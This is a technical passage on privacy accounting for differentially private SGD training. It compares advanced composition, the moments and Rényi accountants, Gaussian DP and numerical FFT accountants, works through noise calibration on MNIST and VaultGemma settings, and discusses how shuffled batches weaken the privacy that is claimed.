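σ ≈ 2q·√(T · ln(2/δ) · ln(2.5qT/δ))/ε.

This is the order of growth that Abadi and colleagues state for advanced composition, q√(T log(1/δ) log(T/δ))/ε. One logarithm comes from the composition theorem and the other from the Gaussian rule. Both approximations make σ slightly too small, so the formula shows how the noise grows but should not be used to set it. It also requires ε₀ to be below about 1, which means ε must be below about q√(2T ln(2/δ)).

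Ignoring the logarithms, four times as many steps require twice the noise. Doubling the dataset with the same batch size and number of steps halves q, and therefore σ.

Under this formula, larger batches also reduce the noise in the average gradient for a fixed number of passes over the data. A run that makes E passes has T = E/q steps, so σ is proportional to √(qE). The average gradient of a batch of qn records has noise of size σC/(qn), which is proportional to √(E/q)/n. Making the batch four times as large therefore doubles σ but halves the noise in the average gradient.

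If σ and ε are both fixed, q²T must stay roughly constant. The number of steps allowed is then roughly proportional to 1/q², and the number of passes over the data is roughly proportional to 1/q.

### The noise in the 2014 algorithm

Bassily and colleagues chose this balance by setting q = 1/n and T = n². This makes q√T equal to 1, so the dataset size affects σ only through a logarithm.

At each step they multiply the sampled record's gradient, whose length is at most L, by n to estimate the sum over all records. They then add Gaussian noise to each coordinate with variance

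32·L²n²·log(n/δ)·log(1/δ)/ε².

The two logarithms are those in the scaling formula. Neighbouring datasets in the paper differ in one replaced record, so one step has sensitivity 2nL. Multiplying the σ of the scaling formula by this sensitivity gives almost the same expression, with 16 in place of 32.

Their proof follows the recipe forwards in three steps:

1. For a fixed choice of record, the Gaussian noise keeps the loss of a step below ε/(2√log(1/δ)), except with a small probability.
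2. An older amplification bound multiplies this by 2/n, which gives ε/(n√log(1/δ)).
3. Advanced composition over n² steps multiplies the result by √(2n² log(1/δ)), apart from the mean term.

With natural logarithms, the product is √2·ε, and the mean term adds a little more, so the constants as written do not quite give the ε stated in the theorem. *Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, the conference version of the paper by Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, has the same constants.

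The noise itself is sufficient, because the older amplification bound is loose by nearly a factor of 2 when ε₀ is small. For n = 10,000 and a target of (1, 10⁻⁵), the stated noise is 43.7 times the sensitivity, and the Gaussian rule gives ε₀ = 0.151 for each step. The exact amplification formula then gives a total ε of 0.82 over the 100 million steps.

The growth of the noise with √T is also what makes so many steps affordable. A standard result on SGD for convex problems bounds the excess loss after T steps by a multiple of

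R·√(n²L² + d·s²)·log(T)/√T,

where R is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters, d is the number of parameters and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The first term under the root comes from sampling single records. After division by √T it contributes nL/√T, which falls to L at n² steps. The second comes from the privacy noise and contributes √d·s/√T. Under advanced composition s is proportional to √T, so this contribution does not grow with T, apart from logarithms.

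Under basic composition, s would be proportional to T, and at n² steps the noise would contribute about n times as much as under advanced composition. Running fewer steps would not fix this, because even a non-private method that uses only gradients needs on the order of n² steps to make the excess loss independent of n. Bassily and colleagues conclude that advanced composition appears necessary for this kind of algorithm. For pure differential privacy, where the theorem is not available, they instead sample the parameters from a distribution that favours low loss.

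### A run without subsampling

Suppose the insurer trains for T = 1,000 steps, using its full dataset at every step, with a privacy target of (1, 10⁻⁵). Without sampling, q = 1 and step 3 of the recipe is unnecessary.

Basic composition gives each step a guarantee of (0.001, 10⁻⁸). The classical Gaussian rule then asks for

σ = √(2 ln(1.25 × 10⁸))/0.001 = 6.11/0.001 ≈ 6,100.

For advanced composition, δ′ is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and δ₀ is 5 × 10⁻⁹. Since 2 ln(1/δ′) = 24.41, the per-step budget is

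ε₀ = (√26.41 − √24.41)/√1,000 = 0.198/31.6 = 0.00627,

and the Gaussian rule gives σ = 6.22/0.00627 ≈ 990. With the mean term from the 2010 theorem, the answer would be 1,010. The scaling formula gives 972.

Advanced composition thus reduces the noise by a factor of 6, but for Gaussian noise we can find the exact answer. Think of the 1,000 noisy sums as one long vector. One person's record changes each sum by a vector of length at most C, so it changes the long vector by at most

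√(C² + … + C²) = √T·C.

The whole run is therefore equivalent to a single Gaussian release with sensitivity √T·C. Summing the privacy losses gives the same result. In the worst case, each step's loss is normal with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ², as Steinke derives, so the total over T steps is normal with mean T/(2σ²) and variance T/σ². This holds even though later gradients depend on earlier noise, because clipping applies at every step.

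Putting this sensitivity into the exact condition of Balle and Wang, we find that the run is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Φ(√T/(2σ) − εσ/√T) − e^ε·Φ(−√T/(2σ) − εσ/√T) ≤ δ,

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The condition is also necessary if one record's clipped gradient can have length C and the same direction at every step. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ it holds when σ/√T is at least 3.73, which gives

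σ = 3.73·√1,000 ≈ 118.

Advanced composition therefore asks for more than eight times the necessary noise, and basic composition for about fifty times.

### Bounding the tail twice

Most of the excess arises because the recipe bounds the tail of the privacy loss at every step and then again for the sum.

At σ = 990, the privacy loss of one step has a standard deviation of 1/σ, or about 0.0010. The recipe sets ε₀ to 0.0063, which is 6.2 standard deviations, to get a failure probability of δ₀ = 5 × 10⁻⁹. The composition theorem uses only the pair (ε₀, δ₀), so its bound has to cover the worst mechanism with that pair. That mechanism is randomised response with a leak, and its privacy loss is +0.0063 or −0.0063 at every step without a leak.

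A sum of 1,000 such losses has a standard deviation of about 0.198. The theorem's bound is 4.9 of these standard deviations, or 0.98, plus a mean term of 0.02, which together give the target of ε = 1. But the true total loss has a standard deviation of only 0.032, so a loss of 1 is 31 standard deviations from the mean. At this noise level the run actually satisfies ε ≈ 0.098 at δ = 10⁻⁵, about a tenth of the target.

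The recipe in effect multiplies two tail factors, 6.2 and 4.9, although a single factor of 3.7 would be enough. The two factors are why its scaling formula has a logarithm for each bound.

Sharper versions of the two bounds help only partly. Replacing the classical Gaussian rule in step 4 by the exact condition reduces σ from 990 to about 665. This is a larger saving than in the earlier example at ε = 0.5, because the classical analysis is especially loose when ε is small. It requires the loss L to exceed ε with probability at most δ. Balle and Wang's exact condition is

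P(L ≥ ε) − e^ε·P(L′ ≤ −ε) ≤ δ,

where L′ is the loss with the two datasets exchanged. The classical analysis leaves out the second term, which is nearly as large as the first when ε is close to zero. At σ = 665, the loss of a step exceeds ε₀ with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 3,000 times the δ₀ that we allowed. Subtracting the second term brings this down to 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the step does meet its guarantee.

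If we also replace advanced composition with the optimal bound of Kairouz and colleagues, σ falls to about 520. That is still more than four times the exact answer, even though each of the two results is optimal for its own task. The remaining excess comes from summarising each step by a single (ε₀, δ₀) pair.

Dwork notes in *Differential privacy* that loose bounds make a deployment more conservative than it needs to be, which sacrifices much of the potential utility under heavy composition. Training with σ = 990 adds eight times the necessary noise to every update and provides more privacy than required.

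### A typical DP-SGD run

When each step uses a random batch, the total privacy loss is no longer normally distributed, so the steps can't be treated as one large release. Abadi and colleagues compared accounting methods at a sampling rate of q = 0.01, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. These settings match their experiments on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, where the average batch had 600 images and 100 passes over the data take T = 10,000 steps.

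We start with the forward calculation. The recipe sets δ₀ = 10⁻⁵/(2 · 0.01 · 10,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁸. The classical rule gives

ε₀ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ₀))/4 = 1.46.

This is outside the range for which the rule has a general proof, but the exact condition confirms that σ = 4 satisfies this pair, with some room to spare. Sampling reduces the per-step value to

ε₁ = ln(1 + 0.01·(e^1.46 − 1)) = 0.0325.

The square-root term in the composition theorem is then 16.1 and the mean term is 5.3, so the total ε is about 21. With the 2010 mean term, the total is about 27. Under basic composition, all of δ goes to the steps, which makes ε₁ slightly smaller, at 0.0313, but the total over 10,000 steps is 313.

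None of these totals is a useful guarantee.

We can run the recipe backwards to find how much noise would bring ε down to 1.26. Advanced composition requires ε₁ = 0.00249 and ε₀ = 0.222, so σ must be about 26. Basic composition requires a σ of about 457. A tighter analysis of the same run shows that σ = 4 is enough.

| Method | ε at σ = 4 | σ for ε = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition, classical Gaussian rule | 313 | 457 |
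| Basic composition, exact Gaussian condition | 223 | 293 |
| Advanced composition, classical Gaussian rule | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| Advanced composition, exact Gaussian condition | 14.3 | 20.0 |

The analyst could stop training early instead of raising the noise. With σ = 4 and the classical rule, advanced composition allows only about 100 steps, or one pass over the data, before the total ε exceeds 1.26. The exact Gaussian condition extends this to about 200 steps. Both are a small fraction of the 10,000 steps that this noise level actually supports.

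### The published baselines

Abadi and colleagues report much lower values of ε for advanced composition than the calculation above gives. For σ = 4, they report 9.34 after 10,000 steps and 24.22 after 40,000, but they do not explain how they computed these figures.

We can reproduce both figures almost exactly by changing one assumption in the forward calculation. If sampling simply multiplied ε₀ by q, the per-step value for 10,000 steps would be 0.0146 instead of 0.0325. The classical Gaussian rule, the 2010 theorem and an equal split of δ would then give a total of 9.35 for 10,000 steps and 24.28 for 40,000.

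| Calculation at σ = 4 | T = 10,000 | T = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 9.34 | 24.22 |
| qε₀ in place of ε₁, 2010 theorem | 9.35 | 24.28 |
| Exact amplification, 2010 theorem | 26.8 | 84.4 |
| Exact amplification, mean term Tε₁²/2 | 21.3 | 59.1 |
| The same, with the exact Gaussian condition | 14.3 | 38.6 |

The agreement at both points suggests that the published curve used qε₀, although ε₀ is about 1.5 here, too large for that approximation. This fits the paper's first version, which gives the guarantee of one step as (qε₀, qδ₀) without any restriction. The final version changes this to (O(qε₀), qδ₀) for ε₀ ≤ 1, where the O allows for a constant factor, but keeps the same two figures.

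The paper also makes a small error when solving the Gaussian rule for δ, using a factor of 4/5 instead of 5/4. Using 4/5 would give 9.20 and 23.9, which are further from the published values, so the error probably did not affect the curve.

If this reconstruction is right, the baseline values of ε are lower than advanced composition can prove. The run still satisfies them, because a tighter analysis proves a much smaller ε, and correct baselines would have made the paper's new accounting method look better. But the figure of 9.34 would not be a valid example of advanced composition, and anyone who calibrates noise with qε₀ at such values of ε₀ could end up with less privacy than they report.

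### Where the recipe is still useful

There is little reason to use advanced composition any more for the final noise setting of a DP-SGD run. In *DPlis*, a method that smooths the loss function for private training, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) state the 2010 theorem as one way to add up the privacy loss over the steps, but they note that it is not tight and calculate ε with software. The example in *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting*, from the private training library JAX Privacy, passes a noise multiplier of 3, a sampling rate of 0.1 and 512 steps to a numerical privacy accountant without first converting each step to an (ε, δ) pair.

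The scaling formula remains a quick way to see how the parameters of a run trade off. It shows that the noise grows with q√T, whereas a numerical accountant returns one value of ε at a time. Tighter methods remove one of the formula's logarithms but keep the main factor q√T/ε over a wide range of settings. An analyst can use the formula to choose between more steps and larger batches, then compute the exact value of σ with a numerical accountant.

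Advanced composition also provides a check on that software. A correctly computed bound from advanced composition is an upper limit on the true ε, so if an accountant that is supposed to be tight gives an ε above 14.3 for the run above, either the program or its inputs contain a mistake.

Constants and logarithmic factors often do not matter in proofs. Bassily and colleagues needed only the growth with √T for their error bound. The theorem's generality helps here, because the proof can be written without tracking the distribution of the noise.

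Finally, some mechanisms come with an (ε, δ) guarantee and nothing else. Smith still teaches the theorem in this form, for any sequence of (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithms. Suppose the insurer buys a forecasting model that a vendor retrains every week on the same employees' records, and the vendor guarantees (0.1, 10⁻⁸) for each version but keeps the training method secret. Without σ, q or the number of steps, a DP-SGD accountant has nothing to work with. Over 52 weeks, basic composition gives a total ε of 5.2. Advanced composition with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ gives

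0.1·√(2 · 52 · 13.82) + 52 · 0.005 ≈ 4.05,

with a total δ of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The optimal composition bound would be somewhat smaller, but the insurer can do no better than that without learning more about how the vendor trains the model.

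## Tighter privacy accounting for the same training run

The advanced composition recipe reduces each step's privacy loss to one pair (ε₀, δ₀). But the noise in DP-SGD has a known distribution, so we can track a description of the whole privacy loss over all T steps and convert it to (ε, δ) only at the end. A procedure that computes the total guarantee is called a privacy accountant.

The accountants below all start from the same pair of distributions. Divide the noisy sum by the clipping norm C, subtract what the other records contribute, and look only along the direction of Bob's gradient. Each step then gives a single number z. Without Bob's record, z has the normal distribution p₀ = N(0, σ²). With it, Bob is in the batch with probability q, and in the worst case his gradient has length C, so z comes from the mixture

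p = (1 − q)·p₀ + q·p₁, where p₁ = N(1, σ²).

The privacy loss of the step is the logarithm of p(z)/p₀(z), or of the inverse ratio when the datasets are exchanged.

For the run from the previous section, with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, this loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0025. Even a z three standard deviations above zero gives a loss of only 0.01, while the recipe counted ε₁ = 0.0325 for each step.

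### The moments accountant

Abadi and colleagues introduced the first accountant of this kind for DP-SGD together with the algorithm. It tracks the log moments of the privacy loss L,

K(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)],

taking the largest value over all neighbouring datasets and all earlier outputs. Two properties make K useful:

1. Log moments add up, even when each step depends on earlier outputs. The argument is the one that proved the martingale bound for advanced composition.
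2. By Markov's inequality, the total loss exceeds ε with probability at most e^(K(λ) − λε). The run is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private with δ = min over λ of e^(K(λ) − λε).

For one step of DP-SGD, K(λ) is the logarithm of the larger of two integrals:

E₁ = E[(p₀(z)/p(z))^λ] with z drawn from p₀,

E₂ = E[(p(z)/p₀(z))^λ] with z drawn from p.

The accountant evaluates both numerically for a range of λ. Abadi and colleagues found that values up to 32 were enough for their settings.

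We can get close to the answer by hand. Let Y = p₁(z)/p₀(z). Then p/p₀ = 1 + q(Y − 1), and E₂ equals the mean of (1 + q(Y − 1))^(λ+1) with z drawn from p₀. Expand this in powers of q. The linear term vanishes because Y has mean 1, and the variance of Y is e^(1/σ²) − 1, so

K(λ) ≈ q²·λ(λ + 1)·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2.

Sampling therefore reduces the log moments by a factor of about q².

For 10,000 steps, q²T = 1 and the total is 0.0322·λ(λ + 1). Solving the tail bound for ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives

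ε = 0.0322·(λ + 1) + 11.51/λ.

This gives ε = 2.50 at λ = 5, 1.25 at λ = 19 and 1.42 at λ = 32, so the best choice of λ is near 19. Computing the integrals exactly raises the minimum to 1.26, the published value for 100 epochs (passes over the data). For 400 epochs, Abadi and colleagues report 2.55, but recomputing the integrals gives 2.58. The lowest values from advanced composition for the same two runs were 14.3 and 38.6.

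With this accounting, their networks reached 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8.

### The noise it requires

In general form, the result is that constants c₁ and c₂ exist such that DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

σ ≥ c₂·q·√(T·log(1/δ))/ε and ε < c₁·q²T.

Advanced composition needs an extra factor of √log(T/δ). To see what this is worth, minimise the tail bound with the approximation for K(λ) above. For large σ the result is

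σ ≈ q·√(2T·ln(1/δ))/ε,

which for the MNIST run is about a sixth of what the scaling formula for advanced composition gives.

The condition on ε matters in practice. The quadratic approximation for K(λ) holds only for moderate λ, because E₂ also contains the term

q^(λ+1)·e^(λ(λ+1)/(2σ²)),

which comes from the batches that do include Bob. The term is negligible at first and explodes once λ passes about 2σ²·ln(1/q). If ε is large relative to q²T, the formula returns a σ so small that the best λ lies beyond this point, and the formula then promises more privacy than the run delivers. The theorem leaves c₁ and c₂ unspecified, so the published figures come from the numerical integrals.

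### Concentrated and Rényi differential privacy

The log moments are rescaled Rényi divergences from information theory. The divergence of order a between a mechanism's two output distributions is K(a − 1)/(a − 1). It approaches the mean privacy loss as a → 1 and the maximum loss as a → ∞.

In this notation, Bun and Steinke's concentrated differential privacy requires K(λ) ≤ λ(λ + 1)ρ for every λ > 0, so a single number ρ bounds the divergences of all orders.

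As we have seen, advanced composition follows from this definition. Abadi and colleagues derive it in a similar way, by bounding K(λ) for a mechanism about which we know only ε₀. The theorem is therefore the moments accountant's result when we know nothing else about each step. For DP-SGD we can compute K(λ) directly, which makes the accounting tighter.

For the earlier run of 1,000 steps on the full dataset, with a target of (1, 10⁻⁵), concentrated differential privacy gives σ = 155, compared with 990 from advanced composition and an exact value of 118.

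Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) doesn't capture the privacy gained from subsampling. Its bound must hold at every order λ, and one term grows so quickly at large λ that ρ must be at least 1/(2σ²) per step, as if every record were in every batch. For the MNIST run, this gives a total ρ of 312.5 and an ε of about 432.

Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov proposed in 2017, avoids the problem by allowing a separate bound at each order, so we can ignore the orders at which subsampling does not help. The moments accountant became part of this framework, and people now usually call it Rényi accounting.

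### Gaussian differential privacy

Most of the remaining slack in the moments accountant comes from Markov's inequality. The log moments of the MNIST run are almost exactly those of a normal privacy loss with ρ = 0.0322. If the loss were normal, we could use its exact tail.

Gaussian differential privacy, due to Dong, Roth and Su, makes this precise. A mechanism is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is never easier than telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) on the basis of one draw. A step on the full dataset has μ = 1/σ, and under composition the squares of the μ values add up. With subsampling, no single step has this form. But the total loss is a sum of many small terms, so a central limit theorem applies, and the run approaches Gaussian differential privacy with

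μ = q·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Bu and others found this limit for Poisson sampling in 2019. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that the same limit holds when each record goes to one random step per epoch.

For the MNIST run, μ = 0.254. Substituting this for Δ/σ in the exact condition for Gaussian noise gives ε = 0.94 after 100 epochs and 2.03 after 400. Calculating ε directly from the exact loss distribution gives 0.95 and 2.03, so the limit is accurate to within 1% here.

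| Method, at σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε, 100 epochs | ε, 400 epochs | σ for ε = 1.26, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced composition, exact Gaussian condition | 14.3 | 38.6 | 20.0 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 | 2.58 | 4.00 |
| Gaussian limit | 0.94 | 2.03 | 3.10 |
| Exact loss distribution | 0.95 | 2.03 | 3.12 |

The Gaussian limit does not give a guaranteed upper bound on ε, however, and can badly underestimate it. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) show this in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* for q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. After 2,000 steps, the Gaussian limit gives ε ≈ 0.39 and the moments accountant gives about 2.3. The true value lies between them.

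A simple attack rules out ε = 0.39 at the stated δ. Suppose the attacker decides that Bob's record was used if any of the 2,000 values of z exceeds 4.45. This happens with probability 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ if the record was used and 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ if it was not. The first probability exceeds e^0.39 times the second by 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so at ε = 0.39, δ must be at least 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, or 34 times the stated value.

The limit fails here because Bob is in only two batches on average and the noise is low, so one revealing step can dominate the total privacy loss. The normal curve assigns far too little probability to such events.

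### Numerical accountants

Numerical accountants compute the distribution of the total loss itself. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) is an early example. The method has four steps:

1. Find a pair of distributions that is at least as easy to tell apart as the mechanism's outputs on any two neighbours. For DP-SGD this is the pair p and p₀.
2. Compute the distribution of the privacy loss for one step and round it to a grid of evenly spaced values.
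3. Combine the steps. The distribution of a sum of independent variables is the convolution of their distributions. The fast Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so for T identical steps the program transforms once, raises every entry to the power T and transforms back.
4. Read off δ for any ε as the sum of P(L = ℓ)·(1 − e^(ε − ℓ)) over all grid values ℓ above ε.

The last formula is the exact definition of δ, so the method doesn't need a tail inequality, which would loosen the bound. It also works for mechanisms whose privacy loss has no finite moments, which Rényi accounting can't handle. The remaining errors come from rounding and from cutting off the ends of the distribution.

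Rounding errors accumulate over the steps. Rounding every privacy loss up to a grid of width 0.0001 gives a safe upper bound, but over 10,000 steps it can add as much as 1 to the total. Reducing that to 0.01 requires a grid a hundred times finer.

Gopi and colleagues instead round to the nearest grid point, then shift the whole distribution to make its mean exact. The rounding errors then have mean zero and largely cancel. On the same grid, Hoeffding's inequality bounds their sum by about 0.03, except with probability 10⁻⁸. The grid width can therefore shrink as 1/√T rather than the 1/T that earlier methods needed, and the running time for T identical steps grows roughly as √T instead of T^1.5. The program uses the error bounds to report upper and lower limits on ε. In their tests on DP-SGD, the two limits nearly coincided, and the computation was a few orders of magnitude faster than earlier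 methods at similar accuracy.

*Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022) improved the rounding in a different way. For one step, the exact curve of δ against e^ε is convex, while a loss distribution on a grid gives a curve made of straight segments between the grid points. The method joins the exact values at those points with straight lines. Because the exact curve is convex, the joined curve never falls below it, so the guarantee stays valid. No other valid curve on the same grid can be lower, because it must be at least as high as the exact curve at each grid point.

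They tested the new method at q = 0.01 and σ = 1 against the version then in Google's differential privacy library. The new method gave similar values of ε on a grid 67 times as coarse and ran about 300 times as fast. It was also tighter and faster than the program of Gopi and colleagues on equal grids.

Neither program fully accounts for floating-point error. Doroshenko and colleagues estimate that arithmetic errors change δ by less than 10⁻¹¹ in their experiments, but call this a heuristic, not a formal guarantee. They also report that Gopi and colleagues had numerical problems at δ around 10⁻⁹. This matters for very large datasets, where δ has to be that small.

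### Choosing σ with an accountant

An accountant computes ε from σ, but the analyst has a target ε and needs to find σ. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes standard calibration as finding the smallest noise scale that meets the target. A binary search can find this σ because more noise always gives a smaller ε.

For the MNIST run with a target of (1.26, 10⁻⁵), we know that σ = 4 is enough and can start with the interval from 2 to 4:

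| σ tried | ε | Next interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.32 | 3 to 4 |
| 3.5 | 1.10 | 3 to 3.5 |
| 3.25 | 1.20 | 3 to 3.25 |
| 3.125 | 1.258 | 3 to 3.125 |

After four trials, the search is within 0.2% of the best value, 3.12. The analyst should use the upper end of the final interval, since the lower end has not met the target. Exact accounting requires 22% less noise than the moments accountant in this run. Tracking the moments had already provided most of the improvement over advanced composition by reducing the noise from 20 to 4.

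The search assumes the analyst fixes the sampling rate, the number of steps and the noise schedule before training, as Abadi and colleagues did.

Numerical accounting is now common. Opacus, a private-training library for PyTorch, uses the algorithm of Gopi and colleagues by default. Google's accounting library includes both Rényi and numerical accountants, and the caller chooses between them.

Google used the numerical one for VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained with DP-SGD from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report by Sinha, Mesnard and others, gives these settings:

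| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Protected unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |

The noise multiplier is less than a sixth of the one in the MNIST run, but the far lower sampling rate helps compensate for this. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences, so q is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵ and the run makes about four passes over the data. The large batches also reduce the noise in the average gradient. The standard deviation of that noise, relative to C, is σ divided by the batch size, which is more than 5,000 times smaller than in the MNIST run.

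The computed ε depends heavily on the choice of accountant in this regime. With q ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant would give an ε between 3.5 and 4, while the Gaussian limit would give about 0.3, a small fraction of the true value. The formula σ ≈ q√(2T ln(1/δ))/ε also does not apply, because q²T is about 0.0002 and ε = 2 is far outside the formula's range. It would give σ ≈ 0.04, less than a tenth of the noise the run needed.

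### Calibrating to attack risk

Few people can say what ε = 2 means for someone whose record is in the data, so analysts often translate it into the success rate of a membership inference attack, in which the attacker guesses whether a record was used. Kulynych and colleagues show that this translation leads to more noise than necessary, because the bound from a single (ε, δ) pair is higher than the success rate any attacker can achieve.

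The MNIST run at σ = 4 shows the size of the effect. An attacker's advantage is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. A pair (ε, δ) limits it to

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1),

which is 0.44 for (0.95, 10⁻⁵). If membership and non-membership are equally likely, the attacker could then guess correctly 72% of the time. But the run is close to Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 0.254, and the best possible attack on N(0, 1) and N(0.254, 1) is right only 55% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the pair allows a detection rate of 12.9%, while the true limit is 8.2%.

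Kulynych and colleagues therefore extend the numerical accountant to compute the attack rates directly, and run the binary search on those. If the analyst would accept the 12.9% detection rate, σ ≈ 2.07 is enough for the MNIST run, about half the noise. In their experiments, the method likewise reduced the noise by a factor of up to 2. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the lower noise raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points at the same attack risk.

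The saving depends on which attack rate the analyst fixes. Kulynych and colleagues warn against fixing the advantage and recommend limiting the detection rate at a low false alarm rate instead, because an attacker who identifies a few people with near certainty may do more harm than one who is slightly better than chance about everyone. In the MNIST run, σ ≈ 1.08 keeps the advantage at 0.44, but an attacker who accepts a false alarm rate of only 1% could then detect about 12% of members, compared with the 2.6% that the original pair allows. Even when the analyst limits the detection rate, protection can weaken at false alarm rates below the chosen one. With σ ≈ 2.07, the detection rate at 1% false alarms is 3.5%.

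For random-allocation sampling, Ertan and van Dijk give a formula that replaces the search. With M steps per epoch and E epochs, no attack on the final model is right more often than

½ + ¼·√((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1),

if membership is as likely as not. For M = E = 100 and σ = 4 this is 56.5%, close to the 55% from the Gaussian limit, and unlike the limit it is a proven bound. Solving it for σ takes about a microsecond. In their experiments, a single run of a numerical accountant for this kind of sampling took between 6.5 minutes and 7.1 hours, and a search needs several runs. The price is extra noise: on nine single-epoch targets, the formula asked for 7% to 17% more than the smallest σ that any accountant could certify from M, E and σ alone.

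### How small σ can be

Better accounting can't lower the noise indefinitely, because with too little noise the privacy loss really is large. In their paper on the limitations of DP-SGD, Ertan and van Dijk prove a lower limit of σ = 1/√(2 ln M) for one pass of M steps. This limit follows from a simple attack.

Suppose the attacker divides each step's z by σ. Without Bob's record, the results are M standard normal values. With it, one value at a random position is shifted up by 1/σ. The largest of M standard normal values is typically a little below √(2 ln M). If σ is below the limit, the shift is larger than this typical maximum, so Bob's value tends to stand out. The attacker decides that the record was used whenever the largest value exceeds 1/σ. For M = 1,000, this test has a false alarm rate of at most 11% and misses Bob's record less than half the time.

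These error rates imply only that ε ≥ 0.96 for M = 1,000, which would be acceptable, because the attack ignores rare and very revealing outputs. A numerical accountant includes them. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small images, with batches of 128, the limit is σ ≈ 0.29. At that noise level, the accountant gives ε ≥ 19.5 after one pass and ε ≥ 103.7 after ten. For a dataset of 14 million images with batches of 4,096, it gives ε ≥ 28.8 after one pass at the corresponding limit. A useful guarantee therefore needs noise well above the limit. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is almost three times the limit of about 0.22 for its number of steps per pass.

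The paper also concludes that DP-SGD can't combine strong privacy with high accuracy under the usual worst-case assumptions. The theorem does not show this because it does not address accuracy, and the experiments only partly support it. Noise at the limit cut the accuracy of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 40% after ten passes with batches of 128. With batches of 512, accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, although σ was slightly higher. The experiments also used the learning rates that had worked best without noise.

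Abadi and colleagues reached 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with σ = 6. They used batches of 4,000, for which the lower limit on σ is about 0.45, so their σ was about 13 times the limit. They also took the first layers of the network from a model trained on public images. The noise that reaches the model depends on σ divided by the batch size, so a lower limit on σ alone does not set an upper limit on accuracy.

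## Conditions the training run must meet

An accountant calculates ε for an idealised algorithm from a few inputs such as σ, q, T and δ. If the training code forms its batches differently, stops at a point that depends on the results or reuses noise, the accountant still returns a plausible ε, but that value can be far too low.

### Shuffled batches

The accountants in the previous section assume Poisson sampling. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset once per epoch and cuts it into fixed-size batches. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) points out that Abadi and colleagues did this too. They wrote in their 2016 paper that they built batches by permuting and partitioning the examples for efficiency, but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

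Shuffling can give much weaker privacy than Poisson sampling. For one epoch of 10,000 steps at σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Chua and colleagues found that ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Processing the records in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy at this noise level. At σ = 1.3 both values are small, but ε is still at least eight times larger with shuffling (below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling).

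A simple attack explains the figure at σ = 0.5. Take C = 1, and suppose that Bob's gradient is +1 while everyone else's is −1. The attacker wants to know whether the data contain Bob's record or a blank one with a zero gradient. With batches of size b, every batch without Bob's slot sums to −b. The batch with his slot sums to −b + 2 if the record is real and −b + 1 if it is blank. The attacker checks whether any noisy sum exceeds −b + 4.25:

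- If the record is real, its batch needs noise of 4.5 standard deviations, which has probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.
- If it is blank, its batch needs 6.5 standard deviations, which has probability 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹.
- Any other batch needs 8.5 standard deviations. Even with 9,999 of them, the probability is only about 10⁻¹³.

At δ = 10⁻⁶, these probabilities rule out any ε up to 10.99. With shuffling, Bob's record takes a slot that would otherwise go to another record, so the other records reveal his batch, which shuffling was meant to hide. Poisson sampling avoids this because Bob's record doesn't displace another.

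Chua and colleagues prove that at large enough ε, shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling, which can put the same record in several batches of one epoch. But people usually report values of ε in the range where Poisson sampling has the smaller δ.

Those results are for a single epoch. In *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), Chua, Kumar and colleagues extended the lower bounds to several epochs and again found substantial gaps, whether the data is shuffled once or before every epoch. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), Annamalai, Balle and colleagues measured the leakage by attacking models trained on shuffled data. For a small network with a claimed ε of 1.0, they measured at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Across their experiments, the measured ε was up to four times the claimed one.

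Some shuffling code is weaker still, such as a variant that splits the data into batches and then shuffles the order of the batches. Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 1.00 for this variant when the claimed value was 0.1. They found it, or another variant that shuffles only partially, in 2.6% of the public repositories for non-private training they examined. They note that the gaps between claimed and measured ε often appear only with small batches and fairly strong attackers. But ε is supposed to hold against every attacker, so a gap of any size makes the reported value wrong.

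### Poisson sampling with a maximum batch size

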